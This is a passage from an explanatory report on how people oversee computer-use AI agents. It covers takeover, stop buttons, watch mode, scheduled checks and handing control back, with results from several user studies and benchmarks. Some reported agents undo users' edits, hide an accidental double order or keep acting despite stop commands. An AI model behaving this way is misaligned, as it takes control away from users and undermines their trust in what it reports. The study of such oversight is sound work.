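The people in that experiment had nothing else to do. Users of real agents often have other work, so they may not be watching when something goes wrong. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* studied professional designers working alongside an agent in Figma, a design program where several people can edit the same canvas.

The agent took spoken requests and built parts of web pages on the canvas, where a small character showed its position. Ten designers tried a first version and could follow the agent's work without reading a plan. One said, "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening." Five noticed the agent misinterpreting the task before it finished, and four realized from watching it that their instructions had been unclear.

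The agent couldn't tell its own changes from the designers', and sometimes it undid theirs. Designers whose changes were undone stopped intervening while the agent was working. They could still see its mistakes, but stepping in put their own work at risk.

The researchers then built Cleo, which tracks who changed what and updates its plan when the user's edits call for it. Twelve designers used it for two tasks. In a later session, they watched recordings of themselves and explained their choices. The researchers analysed 255 turns, each lasting from a request to the end of the agent's response.

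| What the designer did while Cleo worked | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched it | 70.2% |
| Left it alone and did something else | 69.4% |
| Worked on the design at the same time | 33.7% |
| Gave it new instructions | 26.7% |
| Stopped it | 7.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a designer could do several of these in one turn. In 29.8% of turns, the designer left Cleo alone and never watched it, so a mistake would have gone unseen until Cleo finished. Designers edited, gave instructions or stopped Cleo only after watching it for a time.

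From the recordings and interviews, the researchers built a model of how designers decided what to do. It goes roughly like this:

1. **Do I know what the agent can do?** A designer who didn't know watched, often until Cleo had finished.
2. **Is my own work more important?** If so, the designer left Cleo alone. As their own work neared completion, they went back to watching.
3. **Has something prompted me to act?** The prompt could be a mistake, but it could also be a new idea or a wish to work on the details.
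4. **What would help?** Designers edited the canvas when showing was easier than explaining, and gave instructions when explaining was easier. They stopped Cleo if they thought it couldn't do the task or didn't know how to help.

Designers watching Cleo sometimes saw a problem and let it pass. Some were still learning what Cleo could do and wanted to find out how well it would manage. Others were busy and felt that correcting the problem would be a burden.

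Delegation also changed from minute to minute. A designer might ignore Cleo while choosing a photo and then watch it closely afterward. A control that the user can reach only at the beginning, such as a plan to approve, doesn't fit this pattern well, and neither does a live view that helps only someone who happens to be looking.

Cleo's canvas lets the user and the agent work at the same time, so users didn't have to choose between the two forms of takeover. Some worked on the same element as the agent. Others took over a step without pausing the agent, by completing one of its remaining subtasks while it was busy with another. A rail website has one date box and one "Pay" button, so the user and the agent would have to take turns.

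The study doesn't show how many mistakes designers caught or missed, because the researchers categorized what people did and why. The stakes were also low, since a designer who notices a badly spaced button ten minutes late can still move it, while a user who notices the email ten minutes after step 10 can't retrieve it. Observing 12 designers in a design program doesn't show how often people would watch an agent with access to their bank account.

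### A signal to step in

People who can't watch an agent all the time need something to tell them when to look. Zhang and colleagues analysed 221 Reddit posts about problems with agents that operate websites and apps, and interviewed 14 people who had used such agents. One interviewee, a machine learning engineer, said that handing over to a person requires "a clearly defined signal" of the conditions that call for it. Another wanted agents to display the current situation clearly and wait for confirmation before every sensitive operation, but didn't want constant questions.

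Like a request for help, such a signal works only if the agent detects a problem, and many of the reported agents didn't. One kept selecting the wrong spreadsheet columns, often off by one. Another went in and out of a settings menu looking for an item it never found. An agent that ordered two items by accident didn't tell the user.

Some interviewees preferred limits that don't depend on the agent's judgement. One suggested a maximum payment, and another used time limits and caps on how much text the model could process. Such limits are crude, but they work even when the agent hasn't detected a problem. A £60 limit on the train booking would stop the agent from buying a £200 ticket by mistake, but not from buying a £48 ticket to the wrong city.

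A signal is also of little use if the user can't stop the agent. One interviewee had considerable difficulty ending a task midway. A Reddit user described an agent that got stuck in an error and created new messages every day despite commands to stop. One reason to give users a pause button is that a command typed in the chat works only if the model follows it.

The posts and interviews can't show how common these problems are. The search terms included "mistake" and "fault", so the posts were bound to describe failures, and the agents date from 2025 or earlier. The posts and interviews are most useful as a list of problems that a pause button, a plan or a live view should be able to handle.

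### The limits of watch mode

Watch mode is meant to ensure that someone is watching at the right moment. But software can detect an open page and a moving mouse much more easily than it can detect whether anyone has read the recipient's address.

Feng and colleagues warn that users may be complacent or distracted even when watch mode requires them to watch the agent. They compare it to Tesla's driver-assistance system, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, something they can do while thinking about something else.

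The problem may get worse as agents improve. Kaber and Endsley note that complacency usually develops with highly reliable automation, because people find it easy to trust. Someone who has watched an agent send 50 correct emails has little reason to read the next one carefully, and so may miss a wrong time in it.

Watch mode also depends on detecting which sites are sensitive. If the system misses one, the agent works there unsupervised. If watch mode switches on too often, Feng and colleagues point out, it interrupts the user's own work, and people who have watched the agent on several harmless pages will probably pay less attention to the next.

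Speed also limits watch mode. An agent that submits a list of actions to run together could fill in an email and send it before a person had finished reading the first line. Even an attentive user would see the mistake too late to stop it. For watch mode to protect step 10, the agent has to pause before sending, and at that point it might as well show the user the message and ask for confirmation.

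A small task would probably hold the user's attention better than an instruction to watch. For example, before step 9 the agent could have the user choose the travel date and destination in a short form, then compare the answers with the ticket in the basket. The user would have to think about where they are going, and a mismatch would reveal the ticket to Brighton. None of the experiments described here tested this use of a step takeover as a check, but the idea follows from the finding that people stay more aware when they are doing something.

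### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene in their operation or interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. The overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output.

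The article doesn't favour either form of takeover. A recruitment agent could satisfy the wording on intervention by letting staff operate its browser or take over the step in which it ranks candidates. A stop button alone would satisfy the wording on interruption. An agent that books someone's train would probably not count as high-risk in the first place.

Feng and colleagues propose regulating agents' interfaces, which is a more direct approach. There are precedents. Several countries require marketing emails to include an easy way to unsubscribe, and accessibility laws require interfaces that people with visual or motor impairments can use. The researchers argue that requiring a visible control also forces companies to change the underlying system. For example, a company can't offer a working takeover button unless its agent can halt partway through a task.

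Companies already have reasons to offer such controls because customers like them. Feng and colleagues still see a case for rules, because a company might later remove a control for convenience, under market pressure or after testing a version without it. But they would start with features that companies have little incentive to provide, such as a display showing whether an agent's closed-off workspace is still secure. Takeover would be a lower priority because many products already have it.

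They also want independent evaluators to check that each control behaves as expected. An evaluator could test takeover by pressing the button while the agent is filling in a payment form and seeing whether the agent finishes the payment. A visible plan supports oversight only if it reflects what the agent is doing, so an evaluator would have to compare the plan with the agent's actions.

Rules about interfaces can backfire, and Feng and colleagues recommend measuring their effects on users. In the alarm task, for example, a rule requiring editable plans would have given participants more control, but more of their alarms would have been wrong.

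## How much human time each form costs

Suppose the agent takes five minutes to book the train. The other figures in this sum are also assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

- The user needs 60 seconds to read the ten-step plan and 20 seconds to check each step.
- The agent needs help in 30% of runs.
- A user who takes over the browser needs 120 seconds to fix the problem.
- If nobody notices a failure during the run, putting it right afterwards takes 600 seconds.

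A user who reads the plan and checks every step spends 60 + (10 × 20) = 260 seconds, even if nothing goes wrong. A user who waits for the agent to call and then takes over the browser spends an average of 0.3 × 120 = 36 seconds per run.

That comparison favors environment takeover because it assumes the agent always asks for help when it needs it. If the agent never asks, the user has to watch the whole run, and the average becomes 300 + 36 = 336 seconds. If the agent notices half of its failures, the user takes over for 120 seconds in 15% of runs. In another 15%, the user finds the problem later and spends 600 seconds on it, so the average is 18 + 90 = 108 seconds.

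| Who notices the failure | Average human time per run |
|---|---|
| The agent, every time | 36 seconds |
| The agent, half the time | 108 seconds |
| The user, by checking every step | 260 seconds, plus any repairs |
| The user, by watching the whole run | 336 seconds |

Who detects a failure affects the user's time more than the form of takeover does. Replacing a 120-second browser takeover with a 60-second step takeover would reduce the time in the first row from 36 seconds to 18, while making the user responsible for noticing the problem adds 300 seconds. Detection can also matter more than reliability. An agent that fails in 20% of runs and never detects its failures takes an average of 120 seconds of its user's time, compared with 108 seconds for an agent that fails in 30% of runs and detects half of its failures.

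The sum leaves out the time it takes to discover failures that the agent missed. To find them, the user has to check the result of every run, including the good ones. If each check takes 30 seconds, the 108 seconds become 138. The sum also leaves out mistakes that can't be repaired, such as buying the wrong nonrefundable ticket or sending an email in error.

### CowPilot and the five-second window

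*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of a task people do when they share it with an agent. The CowPilot Chrome extension lets the user and the agent take turns in the same browser. Before each action, it highlights the part of the page the agent plans to use and shows the agent's reason. The action goes ahead unless the user objects within five seconds.

A user who objects can pause the agent, do the next few actions and press "resume". Meanwhile, the extension records what the user clicks and types. A language model then condenses the record into a short list, so that ten key presses in a search box become one action. The agent reads the list before it continues.

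Three of the researchers tested the extension on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses self-hosted websites. They used two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 8B, and compared the results with those of people working alone.

| Who did the task | Success rate | Agent's steps | Person's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 |
| Llama 8B alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 |
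| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 |
| Person and GPT-4o | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 |
| Person and Llama 8B | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 |

With GPT-4o, people did 15.2% of the steps and intervened 0.73 times per task. They usually intervened because the agent was repeating an action that didn't work or had made an obvious mistake, such as opening "Customers" to look for an order.

With Llama 8B, people did almost half of the steps and still succeeded less often than people working alone. A weak agent can therefore reduce its user's accuracy as well as take up their time.

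The person working with GPT-4o did better than the person alone by only six percentage points, which is about five attempts out of 81 if each researcher did all 27 tasks. The researchers also knew the system well, and they acknowledge that the order in which they tried the modes may have affected the results.

The step counts overstate the saving in human time. The person's steps fall from 9.93 to 1.14, a cut of almost 90%, but the person still has to watch the agent's 6.36 steps. Waiting up to five seconds for each of those could alone take 32 seconds per task. Ou and colleagues say that CowPilot requires constant observation and that they want a later version to call the user only for critical steps. They don't report how long the tasks took, so it isn't clear whether sharing the work saved any time.

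The five-second window also gives the user very little protection if they look away. At step 9 of the train booking, the agent would pay unless the user objected within those five seconds.

### Twenty people and 400 tasks

Guo and colleagues used CowPilot with GPT-4o to collect the 400 web tasks from 20 people described earlier, and named the dataset CowCorpus. Each person did ten set tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and ten of their own choice. They gave three main reasons for stepping in:

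- **The agent had made a mistake or was stuck.** It might choose a location filter before finishing a product search, or repeat an action that had no effect.
- **The agent was doing something the user didn't want.** Sometimes it ignored a stated limit, such as shoes under $100. In other cases the user hadn't stated the preference. One example is a user who realizes that the brand of toothpaste matters only when they see the agent choosing one.
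- **The website was too difficult for the agent, or the risk was too high.** People helped with drop-down menus, CAPTCHAs and pages that didn't load properly. Some also took control in advance to prevent a mistake, especially one they couldn't undo.

An agent could learn to detect the first kind of problem, since its history shows the repeated action. The second kind is harder, because an agent can't detect that it has picked the wrong toothpaste if the user hasn't yet thought about the brand.

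The researchers described each person's behaviour with four measures. Suppose a booking takes ten actions, and the user does the sixth and seventh before returning control:

- **Frequency** is the number of interventions divided by all actions, here 1 in 10.
- **Intensity** is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps, here 2 to 8, or 25%.
- **Timing** is the average position of the human steps, here 65% of the way through.
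- **Handback rate** is 100% here, because the agent continues after the only intervention.

They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the 20 people into four groups.

| Style | How often they stepped in | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely | Late | They tended to keep control and finish the task |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | They returned control some of the time |
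| Hands-off | Hardly ever | – | The agent did most tasks from start to finish |
| Collaborative | Selectively and briefly | Earlier | They consistently returned control |

The same agent can take up very different amounts of time for different users. A collaborative user who corrects the date at step 2 can leave the other steps to the agent. A takeover-style user who takes over at step 6 may also do the remaining five steps. A hands-off user does almost no work during the run and depends most on the agent to detect its own failures.

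The four groups are useful descriptions but not firmly established types. The researchers chose the number four, and with 20 participants, the groups average only five people each. The participants were also all between 20 and 30 years old and familiar with AI agents.

The human share of the work differs between the paper's totals and its averages. In total, agents took 2,748 steps and people took 1,476, a human share of 35%. The averages are 7.1 agent steps and 1.6 human steps for a set task (18% human), and 6.1 and 0.9 for a task the user chose (13% human).

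The agent's numbers roughly agree, because 200 tasks of each kind would give about 2,640 agent steps. The same calculation gives only 500 human steps, about a third of the reported human total. That total may count clicks and key presses before the language model condensed them, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The human share of steps could be anywhere from about one in six to one in three, depending on what counts as a step.

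Time is a better measure of the burden on users. On the set tasks, the agent worked for an average of 93.1 seconds and the person for 23.9. On the other tasks, the agent averaged 71.7 seconds and the person 13.8. But because users had to monitor the agent and be ready to step in, a set task could take up their attention for the full 117 seconds. Asked whether they had finished faster than they would have without the agent, participants gave an average rating of 4.05 out of 7, close to neutral.

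These times also leave out some failed attempts. Participants could try a task up to three times, and the researchers kept only the attempt that the participant chose to submit.

### Predicting when someone will step in

Users could stop watching an agent if it could predict when they would want to intervene. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict this from the task so far, the current page and the action the agent is about to take. The models output either "ask the user" or "continue". The researchers tested them on 251 steps, including 37 where people had intervened.

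Accuracy is a poor measure here because people let most steps pass. A model that never predicts an intervention is right 85.3% of the time but useless. The researchers therefore added a timing score from 0 to 1. Predicting an intervention at exactly the right step raises the score, while false alarms before that step lower it, with larger penalties for earlier ones.

The table shows their main results. The numbers of interventions and false alarms follow from the error rates in the paper.

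| Model | Accuracy | Interventions predicted, out of 37 | False alarms | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 85.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always asks | 14.7% | 37 | 214 | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 8 | 36 | 0.147 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 16 | 59 | 0.262 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.1% | 12 | 55 | 0.293 |
| Gemma 27B before training | 23.9% | 34 | 188 | 0.187 |
| Gemma 27B after training | 85.3% | 8 | 8 | 0.303 |

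Training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points, which the paper's summary writes as percentages. Accuracy was very low before training, when Gemma called for user input at almost every step.

After training, Gemma had the same accuracy as a model that never asks, because its eight false alarms cancelled out its eight correct predictions. It missed the other 29 interventions. Its timing score was only 0.01 higher than Claude 4 Sonnet's, which ranged from 0.149 to 0.293 depending on the prompt. With only 37 interventions to predict, a difference that small doesn't show that either model has better timing.

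The training greatly reduced the number of pointless questions, which helps a user who is trying to do something else. Claude predicted four more interventions than Gemma but raised 47 more false alarms.

The time saved in the opening calculation would still be modest. If an agent noticed failures as often as the trained model predicted interventions, it would catch 22% of them. A person would then spend about 148 seconds on average, compared with 180 if the agent noticed none.

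The researchers then added a prediction model to CowPilot to create PlowPilot, which prompts users only when the model predicts they will want to step in. They invited the original 20 participants to try it, and four accepted. Twelve people who had used neither system also took part.

The 16 participants rated PlowPilot 36.8% higher on average than the original group had rated CowPilot. On the question about finishing faster, PlowPilot averaged 5.25 and CowPilot 4.05. These ratings are opinions on a seven-point scale, not measurements of time.

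The comparison is also weak. Most of the people who rated PlowPilot had never used CowPilot, so they couldn't say which was better. The four who returned may have been the ones who liked CowPilot most. The researchers found no significant difference between new and returning participants, but a test with four people in one group could easily miss a real difference. A fairer study would have each person use both systems in a random order and record how long they spent watching, answering and working.

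### When to ask for a check

People can avoid constant watching by using prediction or by scheduling a few checks in advance. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) works out where those checks should go.

They began by watching eight people use Manus, ChatGPT agent and Browser Use for tasks such as planning a trip and editing an image. Seven were unhappy with seeing the results only at the end. When a result was wrong, people usually went through the same four stages:

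1. **Confirm:** they compare the final screen with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnose:** they go back to the beginning and look for the first mistake.
3. **Correct:** they tell the agent how to fix it.
4. **Redo:** they wait while the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

A late check risks a long diagnosis and a lot of repeated work, while frequent checks take time even when the agent has done everything correctly. The researchers turned this trade-off into a formula. Starting from the last step the user has checked, the expected time for a given next check is:

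*time to confirm + (chance of no error × time for the rest of the task) + the sum, over each step where the first error could be, of (chance of that error × time to diagnose, correct, redo and finish)*

The chance that the first error falls at a given step is calculated from the agent's accuracy at each step. If the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, the chance for step 3 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. A computer works backwards from the end of the task, finding the best next check for each possible starting point.

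In one of the researchers' examples, the agent has five steps with accuracies of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and every kind of work takes the same time. A user who has checked step 1 should check again after step 2 and after step 3, then let the agent run until step 5. The next check should come sooner when the upcoming steps are less reliable.

The researchers tested the formula with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. The agents had fixed speeds and made mistakes that real agents had made in earlier trials. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end.

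The scheduled checks cut the average time from 264.70 seconds to 228.86, a saving of 13.54%. The benefit depended on where the error was:

| Position of the error | Change in total time with scheduled checks |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

The train booking helps explain this pattern. If the agent enters the wrong date at step 2, a check after step 3 keeps it from searching, comparing and filling in forms for the wrong day. But checks before step 8 can't catch a wrong seat picked at that step.

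Participants also preferred the scheduled checks, by 39 to 7, with two undecided. Each check took 38% less time than a check at the end because participants had fewer steps to think about. One person said they didn't know where to start looking when they could check only at the end.

The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Every task in the comparison contained an error for the scheduled checks to catch, but when an agent makes no mistakes, the checks only add time. Each person also did one error-free task, which the 13.54% figure doesn't include.

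Much of the time saved was also waiting time. Across the experiment, people spent 13% of each task confirming, 9% diagnosing and 78% waiting for the agent to work. Scheduled checks reduced the work the agent had to repeat by 22%. This helps someone who sits and waits more than someone who would have been answering email in the meantime. The second person may even be worse off, because each scheduled check interrupts them.

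The formula measures only time, and Zhou and colleagues say high-stakes actions should have a mandatory check however accurate the agent is. They also found that people misjudge where checks are worthwhile. Participants expected few checks on the shopping task because it seemed easy, but the shopping agent had the lowest per-step accuracy of the three agents, at 87.5%.

### Who should start the takeover

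*ProSoftArena* has the most direct test of whether the human or the agent should notice a problem. It compares its two modes, takeover by a watching expert and help requested by the agent, on tasks in the code editor VSCode. The models tested were GPT-5 and the open model Qwen2.5-VL.

Each basic task tested one function of the program, while the harder tasks required a series of operations. "Human time" is the average number of seconds per task that the expert spent operating the computer.

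| Model and tasks | Success alone | Success when the expert stepped in | Human time | Success when the agent could ask | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic | 55.6% | 100% | 16.0 s | 55.6% | 0 s |
| GPT-5, harder | 26.7% | 73.3% | 47.5 s | 33.3% | 2.7 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, basic | 38.9% | 100% | 20.8 s | 38.9% | 0 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL, harder | 6.7% | 66.7% | 62.4 s | 13.3% | 2.6 s |

The expert's takeovers greatly improved the results and shortened the work. On the harder tasks, Qwen2.5-VL needed an average of 44.6 steps without the expert's help and 12.5 with it.

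The option to ask for help made almost no difference, because the agents hardly used it. Neither model asked for help on any basic task, although GPT-5 failed 44% of them and Qwen2.5-VL failed 61%. On the harder tasks, GPT-5 asked 0.3 times per task. Since it failed almost three-quarters of those tasks when working alone, it asked for help on at most about 40% of the tasks it would have failed. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 15 harder tasks. If that was the sample size, asking for help let each model complete only one more task.

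The small amounts of human time in the last column are therefore misleading, because an agent that doesn't ask for help uses none of the expert's time but leaves the task undone.

The expert's time is misleading too, because it leaves out the time spent watching the agent. Even without counting that time, takeover may not have saved much work. Across all 13 programs in the benchmark, experts working alone took an average of 14.8 seconds on a basic task and 83.1 seconds on a harder one. The VSCode tasks may have been longer or shorter than average, but an expert who watches an agent through a basic task and then spends 16 seconds fixing it has probably saved no time.

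Takeover makes more sense for long tasks, where a few minutes of help can save an hour of work. Few people want to watch those tasks all the way through, so the agent's ability to ask for help matters more. In tests with a simulated user, Magentic-UI often gave wrong answers without asking for help.

### What better agents change

The agents in these studies are now old. CowPilot and CowCorpus used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and Zhou and colleagues based their simulated agents on how real agents performed that year. Current agents fail much less often on short tasks.

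The clearest evidence comes from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks that take a person about two minutes. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026, and the best system at 90.2%. A month later, Furze wrote in *Computer Using AI is Solved* (2026) that computer use "has, for the most part, been solved". He uses a browser agent to manage parts of his website and update course materials.

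*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim from receipts, bank records and an old report, and a new email changes the task partway through. When the benchmark came out in June, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks.

Agents have improved quickly since then, but two kinds of score are easy to confuse. Epoch AI explains that an agent completes a task only if it passes every check, while the partial score is the average share of checks it passes. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had a partial score of 72.6% on the tasks that work without internet access. It took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for the company's previous model.

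Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9% and full completion of 41.7%. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others. The gap between the two scores still matters for human time, because if an agent does 78% of an expense claim correctly, someone has to find the other 22%.

Results on business tasks are similar. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, compared with 51.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that it scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last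 Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

Fewer failures change some parts of the opening sum much more than others. Keeping the other assumptions the same, the average human time per run would be:

| Failure rate | Agent always calls | Agent notices half | User checks every step | User watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36 s | 108 s | 260 s | 336 s |
| 10% | 12 s | 36 s | 260 s | 312 s |
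| 5% | 6 s | 18 s | 260 s | 306 s |

When the agent's failure rate falls from 30% to 10%, a user who waits for the agent to ask for help spends two-thirds less time. A user who watches the agent work spends 7% less, and one who checks every step saves time only on repairs. Constant supervision therefore becomes harder to justify as the agent becomes more reliable.

Whether supervision is still worthwhile depends on how much time the user loses when a failure is missed. With a 30% failure rate and an agent that notices half its failures, watching saves time only if a missed failure loses the user more than 35 minutes. At a 10% failure rate, the loss would have to be more than an hour and 40 minutes. A wrong seat loses the user less time than that, but an email with private information sent to the wrong person could lose them far more. A user can deal with such cases by checking only the actions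 that matter. Under the same assumptions, checking just the payment and the email takes 40 seconds instead of 260.

Suppose that on a long task the agent works for 40 minutes, fails in 60% of runs and detects half of its failures. A takeover still lasts two minutes, but repairing a missed failure takes half an hour. The user would spend an average of just under ten minutes per run if they waited for the agent to ask for help, and about 41 minutes if they watched the whole run. Both are less than the 1.6 hours the task takes by hand. Delegation can save time even when the agent fails in most runs, provided the user can find and repair the mistakes.

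The agent's ability to notice trouble therefore matters more on long tasks than on short ones. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents often guessed when they should have asked the user, and they spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors. Six of the 108 tasks specifically test whether the agent asks for missing information. On these, Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0% and GPT-5.5 had 43.1%.

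OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better at judging when to ask. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, it can send the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions about minor matters but waits for the user to decide important ones. In the train booking, the agent could ask whether the user has a railcard while it compares journey times. The user could answer in five seconds when they next looked at their phone, and the agent would lose no time unless it reached the payment page before the answer arrived.

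## Repairing mistakes and letting the agent resume

Recovering from a mistake involves stopping the agent, repairing what it has done and making sure it continues from the right facts. Any of these steps can fail while the others succeed. For example, a user can stop the agent in time but leave it with the wrong travel date, or correct the date after the agent has paid for the wrong day.

### Stopping in the middle of a payment

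When the user presses "Stop", the system can abort everything at once, let the agent finish its current action, or let it finish the whole step. Suppose the user notices at step 9 of the train booking that the ticket is for the wrong day. The step is "Pay", which consists of typing the card number, clicking "Pay" and waiting for the website's answer. The result depends on when the user presses the button:

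| When the user presses "Stop" | Abort at once | Finish the current action | Finish the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the agent is typing the card number | No payment | No payment | The agent buys the wrong ticket |
| Just after the agent clicks "Pay" | The payment may go through without the agent finding out | The agent waits and records whether it paid | The agent waits and records whether it paid |

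If the user takes over before the agent clicks to buy a train ticket, the agent should never finish the step. After the click, aborting is the worst choice, because the rail company may already have the request and closing the page won't cancel it. The user then doesn't know whether they own a ticket and may buy a second one.

Developers building an agent with the Eino framework can have it cancel immediately, after the model completes its current response, or after the current tool calls finish, according to CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*. The last option suits payments because it lets a tool's side effects run to completion. But a tool can hang, so CloudWeGo tells developers to set a time limit, after which the framework cancels immediately. If the limit is five seconds and the bank takes eight to answer, the user still won't know whether the payment went through.

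OpenAI's software kit for building agents stops a running agent immediately by default, but developers can let it finish its current turn. AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for teams of agents, also offers both options. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.teams._group_chat._base_group_chat* includes a warning that immediate cancellation may leave the team in an inconsistent state. For example, one agent might have recorded a booking that another still lists as unfinished.

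A "Stop" button doesn't show users which method the developer chose. A better button would abort any action the agent hasn't submitted yet and wait for the result of any action it has already submitted.

### A hotel for the wrong night

Once the agent has stopped, the user can repair the environment or the plan, but repairing one doesn't repair the other. If the user changes "Friday" to "Saturday" in the plan after the agent has bought a Friday ticket, the ticket is still for Friday. Cocoa avoids this problem because its steps produce lists and text, which it can regenerate.

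Taking over the environment causes the opposite problem. Suppose the user has also asked for a hotel in London on the night they arrive, and the agent has added "Book a hotel for Friday night" to its plan. Before the agent pays for the train, the user learns that their meeting has moved, so they take over the browser, change the train from Friday to Saturday and return control. The agent buys the Saturday ticket but still books a hotel room for Friday, because its plan hasn't changed.

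The takeover itself went perfectly, and the user has the right train. The mistake happens later on a different website, where nothing on the screen conflicts with the plan. Several kinds of information could help the agent avoid it:

| What the agent has | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh screenshot | The new train date, if it is still on the page | A change on an earlier page, and the effect on the hotel |
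| A note from the user | The change and the reason for it | Anything the user forgets to mention |
| A log of the user's actions | Every change, including forgotten ones | Whether the user wants the hotel to change too |
| Replanning | Later steps that depend on the old date | The change itself, if the agent doesn't know about it |

#### A fresh screenshot

A screenshot is the easiest of these to provide, since the user doesn't have to do anything. *Nexus* (2026), a paper about a system for running agents across several devices, shows what can happen without one. The researchers changed a web page after the agent had recorded a snapshot of it. In two trials, the agent took a second snapshot before trying to act on the first, and a guard rejected the action both times. In two others, it took no second snapshot, so the guard had nothing newer to compare, and the agent acted on its old plan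 both times. Four trials are very few, but the reason for the failure is clear enough. Software can't detect that a snapshot is outdated unless it takes a new one.

Even then, the old information remains in the agent's context, which is the text and images the model receives before each action. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an online shop that offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more. An agent reads this minimum in a file, and someone then lowers it to 50. When the user asks whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent says no.

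The researchers tested this problem with 40 questions that an agent had to answer from files. Each time the agent read a false statement they had planted, they replaced it with the true one. They compared ways of dealing with the change. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 40.

| What happened after the file changed | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
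| The agent received no warning | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| It received an alert naming the file | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| It had to look at the old and new text | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| The system corrected or removed the old text in its context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

An alert helped only if the agent acted on it. GLM 5.2 answered 17 of 18 questions correctly when it reopened the file after an alert, and 6 of 22 when it didn't. A user who says "I changed something on the booking page" gives the agent this kind of alert. "I changed the train from Friday to Saturday" is more useful because it includes the old and new values.

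The last row shows the researchers' own system, Concord. It also used 46% fewer tokens, the units of text a model processes, than the method of showing both versions. But the perfect scores apply to a narrow test in which every change went through a file-editing tool that Concord was monitoring. Concord would miss a change a user made in another program. It also doesn't revise plans or decisions the agent has already made from the old information. For example, it could correct the train date in the agent's context and still leave "Book a hotel for Friday night" in the plan.

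#### A note from the user

Before the agent reaches the hotel website, the user can send it a note explaining what has changed. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how well web agents use such messages. In each of 165 tasks, they gave the agent an incomplete or incorrect request, then sent the missing information about 60% of the way through.

Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 of the 165 tasks when the message added a requirement, compared with 22 without the message. It did better than the other five models but still failed almost half the tasks. It might have failed some of those even with the full request from the start. Opus 4.5 is also now a year old. In one task, the agent succeeded without the message and failed with it.

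When a message arrives late in the task, the agent has to remember the new fact and also work out which of its earlier actions still apply. It may have set filters, filled in forms or opened pages that suited the original request.

#### A log and a new plan

A log of the user's actions during a takeover doesn't depend on the user's memory. Some products keep one for the agent, and others deliberately don't. In the hotel case, a log would show that the user opened the calendar and selected Saturday, but not whether they still wanted a hotel on Friday, perhaps because they planned to travel down earlier by car.

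The format of the record also makes a difference. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, studied what happens when one AI model continues another's unfinished work. They gave GPT-5.4 different versions of the earlier work and measured how often it met every requirement of a task:

| Record of the earlier work | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|
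| Summary in prose | 42.8% |
| The most recent part of the transcript | 44.7% |
| Organized list of facts, decisions, completed actions and remaining work | 52.1% |
| Complete history | 57.9% |
| The correct state of the task, supplied by the researchers | 85.3% |

Even with the complete history, GPT-5.4 often failed to work out the current state of the task. It did much better when the researchers told it the state. The handover was between models, so this is only indirect evidence about people returning control to an agent, but it suggests that a short entry such as "train date: changed from Friday to Saturday; hotel: not booked" would help more than a long list of clicks.

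Replanning becomes useful once the agent knows about the change, because it can then look for later steps that depend on the train date, such as the hotel and the email to the friend. A sensible handback would combine these aids. The agent would take a screenshot, compare it with the plan and ask, "You moved the train to Saturday. Should I move the hotel too?" The user can answer in a few seconds, and the agent can't get that answer from the screenshot or the log.

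### Why going back doesn't undo everything

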